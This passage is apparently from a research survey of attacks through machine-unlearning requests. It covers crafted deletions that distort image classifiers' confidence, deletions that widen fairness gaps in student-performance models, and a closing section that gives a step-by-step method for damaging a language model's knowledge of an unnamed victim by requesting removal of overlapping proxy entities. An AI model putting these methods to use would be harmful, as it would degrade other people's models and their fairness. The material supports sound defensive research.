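Here $p_c(x_v)$ is the probability the updated model gives class $c$ for victim $x_v$, and $\hat{y}_v$ is the label the model predicts for that victim. The loss measures the gap between the top two classes. If a model gives three classes probabilities of 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03, the gap is 0.83. If a deletion changes these to 0.46, 0.44 and 0.10, the gap shrinks to 0.02, but the predicted label stays the same.

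This is a hinge loss that stops at zero, so pushing a victim far into another class does not lower it further. But the loss does not prevent the label from changing. If the second class overtakes the first by 0.46 to 0.44, the loss is 0, which is slightly better for the attacker than the near-tie. Obadinma and colleagues, who alter test inputs instead of deleting training data, minimise the same gap but accept a change only if the predicted label stays the same. *The Confidence Trap* (2026) describes an attack that changes the links in a graph and also combines the gap with a requirement to keep the label. The deletion study does not report how often its victims kept their labels.

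A second term makes the victims' probabilities look more natural. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, images with many close neighbours tended to be underconfident, while isolated ones tended to be overconfident. An isolated image with unusually low confidence might therefore arouse suspicion. The researchers measure how crowded an image's surroundings are with

$$G(x) = \exp\Bigl( -\frac{1}{K} \sum_{i=1}^{K} \lVert h(x) - h(x_i) \rVert \Bigr)$$

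where $h$ gives the features in one of the network's hidden layers, and $x_1$ to $x_K$ are the $K$ nearest neighbours. An average distance of 0.5 gives a score of 0.61, and an average distance of 3 gives 0.05. For each victim, the attacker takes held-out records that have high scores and the victim's predicted label, averages their probabilities, and adds a penalty for the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the victim's probabilities and that average. The reference records share the victim's label, so the penalty probably also makes a change of label less likely.

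The paper supports this link between crowding and confidence with a theorem about a two-class logistic model. When the training set is large, the model's overconfidence is roughly proportional to the number of features divided by the number of training records. But the theorem concerns the total amount of data, not the density around a particular image, and it predicts that more data reduces overconfidence, not that it causes underconfidence. The evidence for the pattern therefore comes mainly from CIFAR-10.

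### Matching gradients instead of simulating deletions

Instead of simulating the deletion for every draft of the request, the attacker in the 2025 study compares two directions. Write the operator's update as $\theta_F = \theta^* - \tau \Psi_F$, where $\Psi_F$ depends on the forget set and $\tau$ is a small step size. If $\ell$ is the full attack loss, a first-order approximation gives

$$\ell(\theta_F) - \ell(\theta^*) \approx -\tau \, \nabla \ell(\theta^*) \cdot \Psi_F$$

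For an update of a given length, the attack loss falls fastest when $\Psi_F$ points in the same direction as the attack gradient $\nabla \ell(\theta^*)$. The attacker therefore looks for the forget set that maximises the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\max_F \; \frac{\nabla \ell(\theta^*) \cdot \Psi_F}{\lVert \nabla \ell(\theta^*) \rVert \, \lVert \Psi_F \rVert}$$

For a plain deletion with the first-order method, $\Psi_F$ is the negative sum of the deleted records' loss gradients. All these gradients are taken at the model's current weights, so the attacker can compute them once and try many combinations of records. The search starts from several random sets of record weights and keeps the best result.

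The shortcut can lead to a weaker attack because the cosine ignores the length of the update. Suppose the attack gradient is (1, 0) and two available records have loss gradients of (−2, 0.5) and (−1, −2). Deleting the first record gives $\Psi_F = (2, -0.5)$ and a cosine of 0.97. Deleting both gives (3, 1.5) and a cosine of 0.89, so the search ranks deleting the first record alone higher. But with $\tau = 0.01$, deleting both would lower the attack loss by about 0.03, compared with 0.02 for the first record.

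### How much the ECE rose

The main experiment combined overconfidence and underconfidence attacks to maximize the errors in confidence. The target was a ResNet-18, and the operator used the first-order method. The table compares the ECE after deleting random records and after deleting chosen ones, for six ways of estimating confidence.

| Confidence estimate | CIFAR-10, random | CIFAR-10, chosen | CIFAR-100, random | CIFAR-100, chosen | ImageNet-100, random | ImageNet-100, chosen |
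|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.100 | 0.338 | 0.209 | 0.431 | 0.191 | 0.353 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.115 | 0.287 | 0.207 | 0.391 | 0.151 | 0.255 |
| MC dropout | 0.107 | 0.313 | 0.198 | 0.363 | 0.240 | 0.291 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.138 | 0.242 | 0.206 | 0.293 | 0.199 | 0.347 |
| Ensemble temperature scaling | 0.138 | 0.278 | 0.212 | 0.301 | 0.212 | 0.345 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.097 | 0.206 | 0.206 | 0.282 | 0.143 | 0.190 |

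Softmax scores are the network's ordinary output probabilities. A deep ensemble averages the outputs of several separately trained networks, while MC dropout averages repeated predictions from one network with random units switched off. The last three methods correct a trained model's probabilities using held-out data. Temperature scaling, for instance, divides all the model's raw scores by a single number.

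The chosen deletions did more harm than random ones in all 18 comparisons. With softmax scores on CIFAR-10, the ECE was 0.100 before any deletion, stayed at 0.100 after random deletions and rose to 0.338 after chosen ones. Random deletions changed the ECE by at most 0.013 on the two CIFAR datasets. They had more effect on ImageNet-100, where the softmax ECE rose from 0.139 to 0.191, about a quarter of the rise caused by the attack. On that dataset, the attack raised the ECE by only about 0.05 more than random deletion did for MC dropout and isotonic regression.

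*Delete and Retain* (2025) also suggests that a non-malicious deletion does not have to change a model's confidence. After a text classifier unlearned an entire class of documents, the gap between its scores for the correct class and the highest-scoring incorrect class did not measurably change on documents from the remaining classes.

On all three datasets in the deletion study, the ECE before the attack was higher with temperature scaling than with plain softmax scores (0.138 instead of 0.100 on CIFAR-10, for example). This is odd, because *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found temperature scaling to be the simplest remedy for miscalibration and often the most effective. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) notes that it also leaves accuracy unchanged. The ECE could be higher if the researchers calculated it on a small group of victims that differ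 from the data used to choose the temperature. The deletion study doesn't specify which examples the ECE covers, how many victims there were or how many records were deleted, so it is unclear how much of the model's behaviour changed or how large a request the attacker needed.

An operator could choose a new temperature after every deletion, but that might not undo a combined attack. A single temperature makes all predictions more confident or all less confident, so it cannot correct a model that has become overconfident about some inputs and underconfident about others.

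The researchers also tested the underconfidence attack on conformal prediction, using skin-lesion images. Conformal prediction gives a set of possible labels instead of a single answer, with the set sized to contain the correct label with a chosen probability, such as 90%. An underconfident model tends to produce larger sets, which are less useful to a doctor. The researchers call the attack highly effective here too, but the paper's text gives no set sizes or error rates.

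### Attacks on labels and two defences

A request designed to force wrong labels may do little to distort confidence, and vice versa. To test this, the researchers ran the selection attack of Zhao and colleagues, which tries to change labels, and measured the model's calibration on the examples whose labels had not changed. They report that their own attack increased the errors in confidence much more. The comparison favours their attack because it leaves out the examples on which the label attack succeeded, but it still shows that an attacker who wants to distort confidence should aim for that directly.

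The attack also remained effective against two defences on CIFAR-10, although the text again gives no figures. One was adversarial training, in which the model learns from deliberately altered inputs, and the other applies the same idea to data poisoning. Both prepare a model for altered data, so there was little reason to expect them to stop an attack that doesn't alter data. Adversarial training may even create a weakness. Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2024) found in *Rethinking Adversarial Robustness in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten* that malicious deletions weakened adversarially trained models more than ordinary ones, although they measured resistance to adversarial examples, not calibration.

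### Transfer to other architectures and unlearning methods

In the black-box tests, the attacker used a surrogate model to choose the records. The study used ResNet-18, VGG-19 and MobileNetV2, and the paper reports that requests transferred to a target model whose architecture differed from the surrogate's. In a second test, the attacker assumed the operator used the first-order method. The paper reports that the attack still succeeded when the operator instead used SISA, selective synaptic dampening, unrolling SGD, Fisher forgetting or the second-order method.

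Both tests measured ECE on CIFAR-10 only. The paper plots the results but gives no numbers in its text, so it is hard to judge how much of the white-box effect survived. The result for SISA is the most informative, because SISA retrains and never uses the deleted records' gradients. Any rise in ECE there must have come from the absence of the records rather than a peculiarity of the first-order update.

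Zhao and colleagues report figures for a similar kind of transfer with their label attack. The table shows how often deletions chosen on one network made another network give a CIFAR-10 image any wrong label.

| Surrogate | Target: ResNet-18 | Target: VGG-16 | Target: MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 100% | 86% | 75% |
| VGG-16 | 100% | 100% | 68% |
| MobileNetV2 | 98% | 72% | 100% |

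Requests built on MobileNetV2 or VGG-16 almost always worked on ResNet-18, but those built on ResNet-18 worked less often on the other two. Changing the unlearning method mattered less. On the Diabetes data, where the attacker wanted a particular wrong label, requests succeeded 88% to 100% of the time when the operator used a different method from the one the attacker assumed. These results make the reported transfer of confidence attacks more plausible, but they do not show how strongly those attacks transfer, since a request can change the predicted label on two models and still change their confidence by very different amounts.

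The 2024 study by Zhao and colleagues found that deleting images similar to a victim also helped adversarial examples transfer. With a ResNet-50 surrogate and ImageNet data, adversarial examples fooled a VGG-19 63% of the time and a DenseNet-121 61% of the time without any deletions. After 30 chosen images were deleted, the rates were 92% and 96%. The results table has no row for random deletions, so deleting other images might also have produced some of the increase.

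In the confidence attack too, the attacker could choose training records to remove from among each victim's $K$ nearest neighbours. Removing similar records with the same label probably lowers the model's confidence by taking away examples that supported its answer, and removing similar records with other labels may raise its confidence.

The black-box attacker must know some of the target's training data, although the paper describes the attacker as having no prior knowledge of the target. The records in the request belong to the target's training set, and the attacker must be entitled to delete them. The paper does not specify the surrogates' training data. If they used the same CIFAR-10 training images as the target, the test was considerably easier than an attack by an outsider who holds only a few of those images.

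In a real service, a victim's nearest neighbours would usually belong to many different people, so an attacker would need to have contributed those records or to persuade their owners to request deletion. It would be easier for attackers to start from records they already own and pick victims that resemble those records, but the experiments chose victims at random.

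## Attacks on fairness

A deletion can leave a model's overall accuracy almost unchanged while shifting its errors towards one group of people. An operator who checks only accuracy would miss this shift, or a change in the model's confidence. The shift can still do serious harm, for example if a university uses the model to decide which students get extra help.

### Measuring the gap between groups

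Suppose a model predicts whether students will pass a course. Its true-positive rate is the share of passing students for whom it predicts a pass, and its false-positive rate is the share of failing students for whom it wrongly predicts one. The model satisfies equalized odds if both rates are the same for two groups, such as men and women:

$$\Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid S=a, Y=y) = \Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid S=b, Y=y) \quad \text{for } y = 0 \text{ and } y = 1$$

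Here $S$ is the student's group, $Y$ is the real outcome (1 for a pass) and $\hat{Y}$ is the prediction. Few models meet this condition exactly. Oesterling, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Fair Machine Unlearning*, measure the shortfall with the Absolute Equalized Odds Difference (AEOD), which averages the gaps in the two rates:

$$\text{AEOD} = \frac{1}{2} \sum_{y \in \{0,1\}} \bigl| \Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid S=a, Y=y) - \Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid S=b, Y=y) \bigr|$$

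If one group has a true-positive rate of 0.80 and a false-positive rate of 0.20, and the other has rates of 0.76 and 0.18, the gaps are 0.04 and 0.02, and the AEOD, their average, is 0.03. If a deletion then lowers the second group's rates to 0.70 and 0.15, the gaps grow to 0.10 and 0.05, and the AEOD rises to 0.075.

This change has little effect on overall accuracy, which falls from 79.5% to 78.75% if the groups are the same size and half of each group passes. The model now misses more of the second group's passing students, but it also makes fewer mistakes about those who fail, which partly offsets the loss. AEOD doesn't show which group is worse off, so a deletion that swapped the two groups' rates would leave it at 0.03.

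### Widening the gap through deletion

Qian, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Fairness in Educational Data Mining*, designed requests that widen the gap in models of student performance. Several of them had also worked on the 2023 attacks that force wrong labels. They use the same two-level search as those attacks but give the outer level a different goal:

$$\max_F \; L_{\text{fair}}(\theta_F) - \lambda L_{\text{train}}(\theta_F)$$

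The attacker computes both losses on the retain set. $L_{\text{fair}}$ grows as the model treats the groups more differently, and $L_{\text{train}}$ is the ordinary training loss. The weight $\lambda$, which Qian and colleagues set to 1, determines how much the attacker prioritizes keeping the model accurate. Calculating $L_{\text{fair}}$ requires extensive knowledge of other people's records, because the attacker needs the group and outcome of every retained student.

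The fairness loss cannot be AEOD itself, because AEOD depends on yes-or-no predictions and therefore has no useful gradient. Qian and colleagues compare the model's raw scores, written $F(x)$, for pairs of students with the same outcome, one from each group. Their individual fairness loss is the average squared difference:

$$L_{\text{ind}} = \frac{1}{n_1 n_2} \sum_{i \in S_1} \sum_{j \in S_2} \mathbb{1}[y_i = y_j] \, \bigl( F(x_i) - F(x_j) \bigr)^2$$

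The groups $S_1$ and $S_2$ contain $n_1$ and $n_2$ students, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}[y_i = y_j]$ is 1 when the outcomes match and 0 otherwise. Individual fairness normally means treating similar people similarly, but this loss counts two students as comparable whenever they share an outcome, however much they differ otherwise.

The group fairness loss averages first and squares afterwards, so that a difference in one direction can offset a difference in the other:

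$$L_{\text{group}} = \Bigl( \frac{1}{n_1 n_2} \sum_{i \in S_1} \sum_{j \in S_2} \mathbb{1}[y_i = y_j] \, \bigl( F(x_i) - F(x_j) \bigr) \Bigr)^2$$

Four students with the same outcome, two in each group, are enough to show the difference:

| Scores in group 1 | Scores in group 2 | Individual loss | Group loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 0 | 2 and 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 and 0 | 1 and −1 | 3 | 1 |

In the first row the groups have identical scores, so the group loss is zero, but the individual loss still includes the differences between individual students. The formula above follows the one Oesterling and colleagues use to make models fairer. The formula printed by Qian and colleagues sums the absolute values of the differences, which would make the group loss 1 in the first row and 2.25 in the second. That contradicts their explanation that individual differences can compensate for one another, so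 the printed formula may contain a slip.

Even with the signs kept, the group loss is an imperfect proxy for AEOD. Suppose the two groups start with equal average scores, and there are as many matching pairs of students who pass as of students who fail. If a deletion lowers the second group's scores by 1 for students who pass and raises them by 1 for students who fail, the changes cancel and the loss remains zero, although both error gaps may have grown. An attacker who uses this loss will tend to find requests that push all of one group's scores in the same direction.

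Qian and colleagues chose losses of this form partly because they are convex, which helps a designer of fair models minimise them. Convexity is less helpful to an attacker, who wants to maximise the loss, because a convex function can have many separate peaks and an uphill search may stop at a low one. The attack therefore starts from four random points, takes 30 steps from each, and keeps the request with the highest score.

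Qian and colleagues built a selection attack, which deletes whole records, and a perturbation attack, which removes part of the information in a record. The search works much as it did in the 2023 attacks. Partial deletion has legitimate uses, such as removing a student's race but keeping their grades. But the algorithm limits only the size of each change, so it could turn a yes-or-no field such as disability into 0.9, a value no genuine record would contain.

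### The effect on gap and accuracy

Qian and colleagues used three datasets:

- OULAD, from the Open University in Britain, has 21,562 students after cleaning. The features include age, earlier attempts at the course and the number of clicks on course materials, and the model predicts a pass or a fail.
- Student Performance has 649 students. Its 33 features cover family background, alcohol consumption and grades from earlier in the year, and the model predicts whether the final grade is high or low.
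- xAPI-Edu-Data has 480 records from an online learning system, including how often each student raised a hand in class.

On each dataset, the researchers trained a logistic regression and two small neural networks, one with a single hidden layer of 100 units and the other with two such layers. In the main tests, they measured the gap between men and women after unlearning with the first-order method. They ran each experiment ten times.

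They report the harm as an AEOD increment ratio, which appears to be the rise in AEOD divided by its starting value:

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\text{AEOD}_{\text{after}} - \text{AEOD}_{\text{before}}}{\text{AEOD}_{\text{before}}}$$

In the worked example, AEOD rises from 0.03 to 0.075, and the ratio of 1.5 is the increase divided by the earlier value. The reported scores are consistent with this calculation because random deletions score close to zero, whereas dividing the later AEOD by the earlier one would give about 1 for a deletion that changed nothing.

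On Student Performance, deleting chosen records from the logistic regression gave a ratio of about 2.1. The ratio stayed below 0.1 for random deletions, whether the records came from the whole training set, only the minority group or only the majority group. On OULAD, the perturbation attack reached about 2.0 against the logistic regression with a budget of 20%, presumably the share of training records that the attacker altered. With the same budget, it also widened the gaps associated with poverty and disability. On xAPI-Edu-Data, the individual loss and the group loss both widened the gap between groups, but the group loss did so more efficiently.

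Whether the attack preserves accuracy depends on the dataset and the model. The table gives test accuracy in percent before unlearning, after the selection attack, and after the perturbation attack with three budgets.

| Dataset | Model | Before | Whole records | 5% budget | 15% budget | 25% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OULAD | Logistic regression | 74.92 | 77.97 | 76.92 | 78.63 | 77.00 |
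| OULAD | One hidden layer | 84.64 | 78.74 | 83.30 | 79.30 | 74.65 |
| OULAD | Two hidden layers | 84.74 | 80.29 | 84.39 | 82.91 | 80.89 |
| Student Performance | Logistic regression | 91.49 | 90.05 | 91.58 | 91.35 | 91.50 |
| Student Performance | One hidden layer | 92.51 | 91.08 | 91.94 | 91.65 | 91.28 |
| Student Performance | Two hidden layers | 91.03 | 91.28 | 91.79 | 91.35 | 91.57 |
| xAPI-Edu-Data | Logistic regression | 82.64 | 75.97 | 76.92 | 76.83 | 77.00 |
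| xAPI-Edu-Data | One hidden layer | 84.58 | 80.83 | 83.30 | 79.60 | 74.65 |
| xAPI-Edu-Data | Two hidden layers | 82.29 | 81.08 | 84.12 | 84.02 | 83.43 |

On Student Performance, accuracy never fell by more than 1.5 percentage points, which an operator would probably take for the ordinary effect of a deletion. On OULAD, the network with one hidden layer lost 5.9 points after the selection attack and 10 points after the perturbation attack with a 25% budget, and an operator would notice losses of that size. Qian and colleagues' conclusion that their attack maintains accuracy is too general for these results. They do not report accuracy after random requests, so readers cannot calculate how much of each fall the attacker's choices caused.

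Some of the figures may be wrong. The accuracies of the logistic regression and the one-layer network with budgets of 5% and 25% are identical for OULAD and xAPI-Edu-Data, down to the standard errors, although one dataset has about 45 times as many records as the other. Somebody probably copied these four results, which include the ten-point fall on OULAD, from one part of the table to the other. The losses after the selection attack do not have this problem.

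### Large ratios from small gaps

The models started with small gaps, so a ratio of 2.1 is less alarming than it sounds. The next table estimates the gap after each attack from the starting AEODs and the reported ratios. The last two rows are transfer tests, in which the attacker built the request on the logistic regression and sent it to one of the networks.

| Attack | AEOD before | Ratio | Estimated AEOD after |
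|---|---|---|---|
| Student Performance, logistic regression, whole records | 0.036 | 2.1 | 0.11 |
| OULAD, logistic regression, 20% budget | 0.108 | 2.0 | 0.32 |
| OULAD, sent to the one-layer network, 20% budget | 0.056 | 1.14 | 0.12 |
| OULAD, sent to the two-layer network, 20% budget | 0.045 | 1.19 | 0.10 |

The first two ratios are nearly equal, but the gap on OULAD grew by about 22 percentage points and the gap on Student Performance by less than 8.

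Student Performance is also small enough that a few changed predictions can noticeably affect the AEOD. Suppose the test set holds a fifth of the 649 students, about 130, and that 20 of them belong to one group and have low grades. Each changed prediction among those 20 moves the group's false-positive rate by 0.05 and the AEOD by 0.025. Three changes that all widen the gap would raise the AEOD from 0.036 to 0.111, an increase of about 2.1 times the original value.

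The starting gap also varied between runs. For the logistic regression on Student Performance, the AEOD before unlearning has a mean of 0.0364 and a standard error of 0.0101. Over ten runs, that implies a standard deviation of about 0.032, almost as large as the mean. If the researchers calculated a ratio for each run and averaged the ratios, runs that started with almost no gap would dominate the average. For example, if the gap grows from 0.01 to 0.08 in one run and from 0.08 to 0.09 in another, the ratios of the increase to the starting gap are 7 and 0.125, which average about 3.6. But the average gap has less than doubled, from 0.045 to 0.085.

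Random deletions started from the same small gaps and hardly changed them, so the effect was still not an accident. But the OULAD result for logistic regression is better evidence of a serious attack, because the dataset is much larger and an average difference of 32 points between the groups' rates would be severe in any school. Accuracy also rose after the attack with every budget in the accuracy table. One reason may be that the original model had room to improve, since the neural networks did almost 10 points better on the same data. The attacker's goal includes a low training loss, so the altered records could have acted partly as extra training. The attack might be easier to notice on a better-trained model.

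### Transfer and shared decision boundaries

In the black-box tests, requests built using the logistic regression model gave AEOD ratios of about 1.14 on the one-layer network and 1.19 on the two-layer network. The gap more than doubled in both cases, so the attack does not need a matching architecture. The same kind of request reached a ratio of about 2.0 on the logistic regression model itself, but measuring how much the attack weakened in transfer would require a white-box attack on each network for comparison.

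Qian and colleagues also report that requests to delete whole records from Student Performance transferred between the first-order method, the second-order method and SISA. They plot these results but don't give the numbers in the text.

They suggest that the attack transfers because unlearned models "tend to share similar decision boundaries and fairness constraints". Zhao and colleagues give almost the same explanation for their label attack. Neither group measured how similar the boundaries were.

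The published figures rule out a strong version of the explanation, in which the two models have the same decision boundary. Such models would make the same predictions and have the same AEOD. Before unlearning, the logistic regression classified 74.92% of the OULAD test students correctly and the one-layer network 84.64%, so if both models were tested on the same students, they disagreed about at least 9.7% of them. Their AEODs were 0.108 and 0.056 before unlearning, and an estimated 0.32 and 0.12 after requests built on the logistic regression with the same budget.

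A weaker version of the claim could still be true, in which the boundaries differ but may move in similar directions, so that the same request harms the same group in both models. OULAD has only eight features, and models this simple probably learn the same main patterns, such as that students who click more often are more likely to pass. Large networks trained on images or text would be much less likely to do so, and the results therefore provide little evidence about transfer between them.

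Another explanation is that the harm comes from the data. When an attacker deletes many successful women from a training set, the remaining records give any model trained on them less evidence that women succeed. Qian and colleagues mention a similar idea in describing the attack. The SISA result gives this explanation some support, as it did for the confidence attack, because SISA retrains without the deleted records. However, the explanation cannot fully account for why the perturbation attack transfers on OULAD, where the altered records' gradients also affect the update.

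A few measurements would help to decide between these explanations:

- Compare the surrogate's and the target's predictions for each group before and after the request. If similar boundaries cause the transfer, pairs of models that agree more should also show more of it.
- Retrain the target from scratch without the deleted records. If the gap grows as much as it did after unlearning, the loss of those records explains the damage.
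- Delete random records with the same mix of groups and outcomes as the malicious request. The existing baselines match only the group, so they leave open the possibility that deleting any successful students from one group would do similar harm.

### Uneven requests without an attacker

Deletion requests can also make a model less fair without anyone intending it, because people in one group may ask for deletion more often than people in another. Cianfarani and Cohen point out that researchers often test unlearning on records drawn uniformly at random, whereas real requests will depend on people's circumstances and on whom they know. Zhao and colleagues tested unequal deletion on COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants. White defendants are the minority in their data, and the fairness gap between black and white defendants grew as the researchers randomly deleted up to half of the white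 defendants' records.

This seems to conflict with the Student Performance results, where random deletions from the minority group barely changed the gap. The difference could be due to the amount deleted or to the much larger starting gap on COMPAS, which was already above 0.25. An operator who sees fairness decline after many requests cannot conclude that someone attacked the model.

The effect on fairness also depends on which group loses records. *Enabling Group Fairness in Graph Unlearning via Bi-level Debiasing* (2025) tests deletions from a graph of German bank customers, with gender as the sensitive attribute. At the same deletion rate, removing records from the unprivileged group introduced more bias and harmed the model's predictions more than removing them from the privileged group. This suggests that an attacker who wants to increase bias would start with the unprivileged group,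 although Qian and colleagues' results show that the choice of records within a group can matter much more than the choice of group.

The unlearning method also affects fairness. *To Be Forgotten or To Be Fair* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2023) tested removing half of either the privileged or the unprivileged group from the training set, and found that SISA with a suitable way of assigning records to shards produced fairer models. However, SISA is not a safe choice in general. Oesterling and colleagues cite other work that found it incompatible with fairness, and Qian and colleagues list it among the methods on which their attack succeeds.

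*Group-robust Machine Unlearning* (2025) shows that when one group dominates the forget set, the model's performance on that group declines, and it proposes reweighting the remaining data to counter this. Suppose 300 of 1,000 training records come from one group and 100 of those are deleted. The group's share falls from 30% to 22%, but giving each of its remaining records a weight of 1.5 restores the share to 30%.

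Reweighting suits honest but uneven requests better than malicious ones. If half of the 300 students had passed and an attacker deleted the records of 100 of those who passed, the pass rate among the remaining 200 would be 25%. A single weight for the whole group would restore its size but not its pass rate. Separate weights for passing and failing students would correct both, but could not replace the information in the records the attacker chose.

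### Fair unlearning methods

Many methods for training fair models add a penalty for unfairness to the loss, which makes deletion harder. An ordinary training loss is a sum with one term per record, so an unlearning algorithm can subtract the deleted record's term. A fairness penalty averages over pairs of people, so deleting one person from a group gives every remaining pair more weight. Most approximate unlearning methods with formal guarantees assume a separate term for each record and cannot handle such a penalty.

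Oesterling and colleagues solved the problem for linear models with two outcomes. Their training loss adds $\gamma$ times the group fairness loss to the usual cross-entropy, so they minimise essentially the same quantity that Qian and colleagues' attacker maximises. To delete one record from a training set of $n$, they update the weights as follows:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta^* + H^{-1} \Delta$$

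$$\Delta = g + \gamma \Bigl( n \nabla L_{\text{group}}(D) - (n-1) \nabla L_{\text{group}}(D') \Bigr)$$

Here $g$ is the deleted record's gradient, including its share of a penalty on large weights, and $H$ is the Hessian of the total loss on the remaining records. $D$ and $D'$ are the training data before and after the deletion. The bracketed part corrects for the record's effect on every comparison between the groups. The method also adds random noise to the training loss, which allows the researchers to certify the update. More noise gives a stronger guarantee but lowers accuracy. A larger fairness penalty also lowers accuracy, so an operator has to balance the guarantee, fairness and accuracy.

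This guarantee covers how closely the update imitates retraining with the fairness penalty, not whether a model retrained that way would remain fair after an attacker has chosen which records to delete. The penalty offers some protection because it discourages any gap visible in the retain set. An attacker would have to find deletions that leave the remaining records looking balanced but lead to unequal treatment of new students. The proof also assumes that the deleted records come from the training set, so it does not cover altered records.

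Oesterling and colleagues tested their method on random, minority and majority deletions, and found that it stayed close to fair retraining in accuracy and AEOD. Qian and colleagues used the same three kinds of request as baselines, and on Student Performance all three left the gap almost unchanged. Good results on them are therefore weak evidence that a method can withstand an optimised request. Qian and colleagues attacked four standard unlearning methods but none designed for fairness. The obvious experiment is to run Qian and colleagues' attack on Oesterling and colleagues' update, with fair retraining as the comparison.

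Later research has extended fair unlearning to other settings. Liu and Shen use distribution correction in *Enabling Group Fairness in Machine Unlearning via Distribution Correction* (2025). *GUIC*, by Wang, Liu and Zhang, combines certified unlearning for graphs with guarantees of individual fairness. *Unlearning Under Imbalance* (2026) introduces a benchmark for uneven unlearning requests to language models that also process images.

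*Machine Unlearning for Federated Socially Fair k-Means Clustering* (2026) deals with hospitals that group similar patients without pooling their records. If a hospital balances two demographic groups using only its own numbers, it can give patients in one group ten times as much relative influence as the overall goal intends. Using group sizes across all hospitals corrects this, but then a deletion at one hospital can make data summaries at the others outdated. The method rebuilds only the summaries that contained the deleted records, and a central server then adjusts the weights.

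Most of this later work concerns honest requests that happen to be uneven. The closest later attack appears to be *FedMUA* (2025). It targets federated learning, in which several clients train a shared model without exchanging their data. A malicious client finds the training records that most influence the model's prediction for one person, then submits an unlearning request that moves those records' features towards that person's. The client doesn't change the labels because the server could easily detect it. Unlearning then changes the prediction, although stronger versions of the attack also make the model less useful overall.

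An attacker could aim such requests at many members of one group, and the errors would add up to a gap that AEOD can measure. However, each request in *FedMUA* changes the prediction for one chosen individual, and many such requests may interfere with one another when the operator processes them together. Qian and colleagues' attack avoids that problem by optimising one request for the whole group.

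## Deletion requests to language models

A deletion request to a language model's operator may name a subject, such as a person or a company, instead of supplying records. The operator then has to work out what to unlearn. *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning*, by Li, Zhu and colleagues, describes how an attacker can use such requests to damage the model's knowledge of another subject. The attacker picks a victim that the operator would never agree to remove, such as a well-known brand or a demographic group. They then request the removal of permitted entities, called proxies, whose internal representations overlap with the victim's. The attacker does not add or alter any data, and the request never mentions the victim.

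### Why forgetting one entity can damage another

At each layer, a language model represents a name as a long list of numbers, which we can treat as a direction in a space with thousands of dimensions. The model represents far more things than the space has dimensions, so the directions cannot all be perpendicular, and some overlap. Researchers call this superposition.

A simple linear model shows the effect on unlearning. Suppose the model's score for its facts about entity $e$ is $w \cdot h_e$, where $w$ is a set of shared weights and $h_e$ is the entity's direction, with length 1. To unlearn a proxy $p$, the operator subtracts $c \, h_p$ from $w$. The score of a victim $v$ then changes by

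$$-c \, (h_p \cdot h_v) = -c \cos \phi$$

where $\phi$ is the angle between the two directions. If the cosine is 0.9, the victim loses 90% as much as the proxy. If the directions are perpendicular, it loses nothing.

Several proxies together can lower the victim's score more than their own. For example, two proxies on opposite sides of the victim might each have a cosine of 0.9 with it and a cosine of 0.62 with each other. With $c = 0.4$, each proxy's score falls by $0.4 \times (1 + 0.62) = 0.65$, and the victim's falls by $0.4 \times (0.9 + 0.9) = 0.72$.

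In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) give the best evidence that overlap causes collateral damage in real networks. They trained six small language models on Wikipedia with a method that separated biology from other subjects to different degrees, then unlearned biology from each. Under two unlearning methods, the models with the most separate representations lost about a quarter as much performance on the retained text as the most entangled model, for the same amount of forgetting. Under a third method, the most entangled model lost only 1.3 times as much as they did. The data and the unlearning methods were the same throughout, but the altered training may have changed more than the overlap. The experiment also tested the unlearning of a whole subject area, whereas Li and colleagues' attack depends on overlap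 between individual entities.

### Choosing the proxies

The attacker needs a model whose internal representations they can read. This is the target itself if its weights are public, and otherwise a surrogate. The search has five steps:

1. Put each entity's name into the same set of prompts, record its representation at every layer, and average over the prompts.
2. Whiten the representations. In a language model they all point in roughly similar directions whatever their meaning, so the attacker multiplies each by $C^{-1/2}$, where $C$ is the covariance matrix for that layer, to remove what they have in common.
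3. Calculate the cosine between the victim and each permitted entity at every layer. A cosine of at least 0.9 counts as an overlap.
4. Discard entities that overlap with the victim in only one or two layers, which may be chance, and those that overlap in too many. The latter tend to overlap with almost everything, so removing them would damage the whole model.
5. Request the removal of the remaining entities with the highest cosines.

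Unlike most white-box attacks, this one involves no simulated unlearning. The attacker uses overlap as a stand-in for harm.

A person reading the request would have trouble identifying the victim. Across about 10,000 overlapping pairs, the names shared little wording, scoring 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1. Their similarity in meaning, measured with a separate text model, was 0.657, but it is hard to tell how unrelated they were without a figure for random pairs.

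The overlap also depends heavily on the prompt. In 30 matched pairs, the average cosine similarity at the overlapping layers was 0.9996 for the names alone. When the names appeared in questions, it fell to 0.26, far below the 0.9 threshold but still above the average of about 0.13 for unrelated entities in the same questions.

### Damage to entities that nobody named

Li and colleagues attacked the openly available models LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. The victims came from CounterFact (general facts), UMLS (medical terms) and SBIC (demographic groups mentioned in social media posts). The attacker chose proxies from 100,000 Wikidata entities. The operator unlearned the proxies with GA or with negative preference optimization (NPO), which trains the model to treat the unwanted answers as rejected responses.

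To measure the damage, the researchers asked what each entity was, what category it belonged to and what it was associated with. A larger Qwen model scored each answer 0, 0.5 or 1 for correctness. The table shows the average drop in this score.

| Model | Victims | Method | Victims, chosen proxies | Victims, random proxies | Unrelated entities, chosen proxies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | General | GA | 0.344 | 0.023 | 0.172 |
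| LLaMA | General | NPO | 0.357 | 0.005 | 0.117 |
| LLaMA | Medical | GA | 0.325 | 0.050 | 0.073 |
| LLaMA | Medical | NPO | 0.388 | 0.067 | 0.043 |
| LLaMA | Demographic | GA | 0.569 | 0.060 | 0.093 |
| LLaMA | Demographic | NPO | 0.536 | 0.044 | 0.083 |
| Qwen | General | GA | 0.145 | 0.043 | 0.077 |
| Qwen | General | NPO | 0.155 | 0.055 | 0.087 |
| Qwen | Medical | GA | 0.242 | 0.072 | 0.050 |
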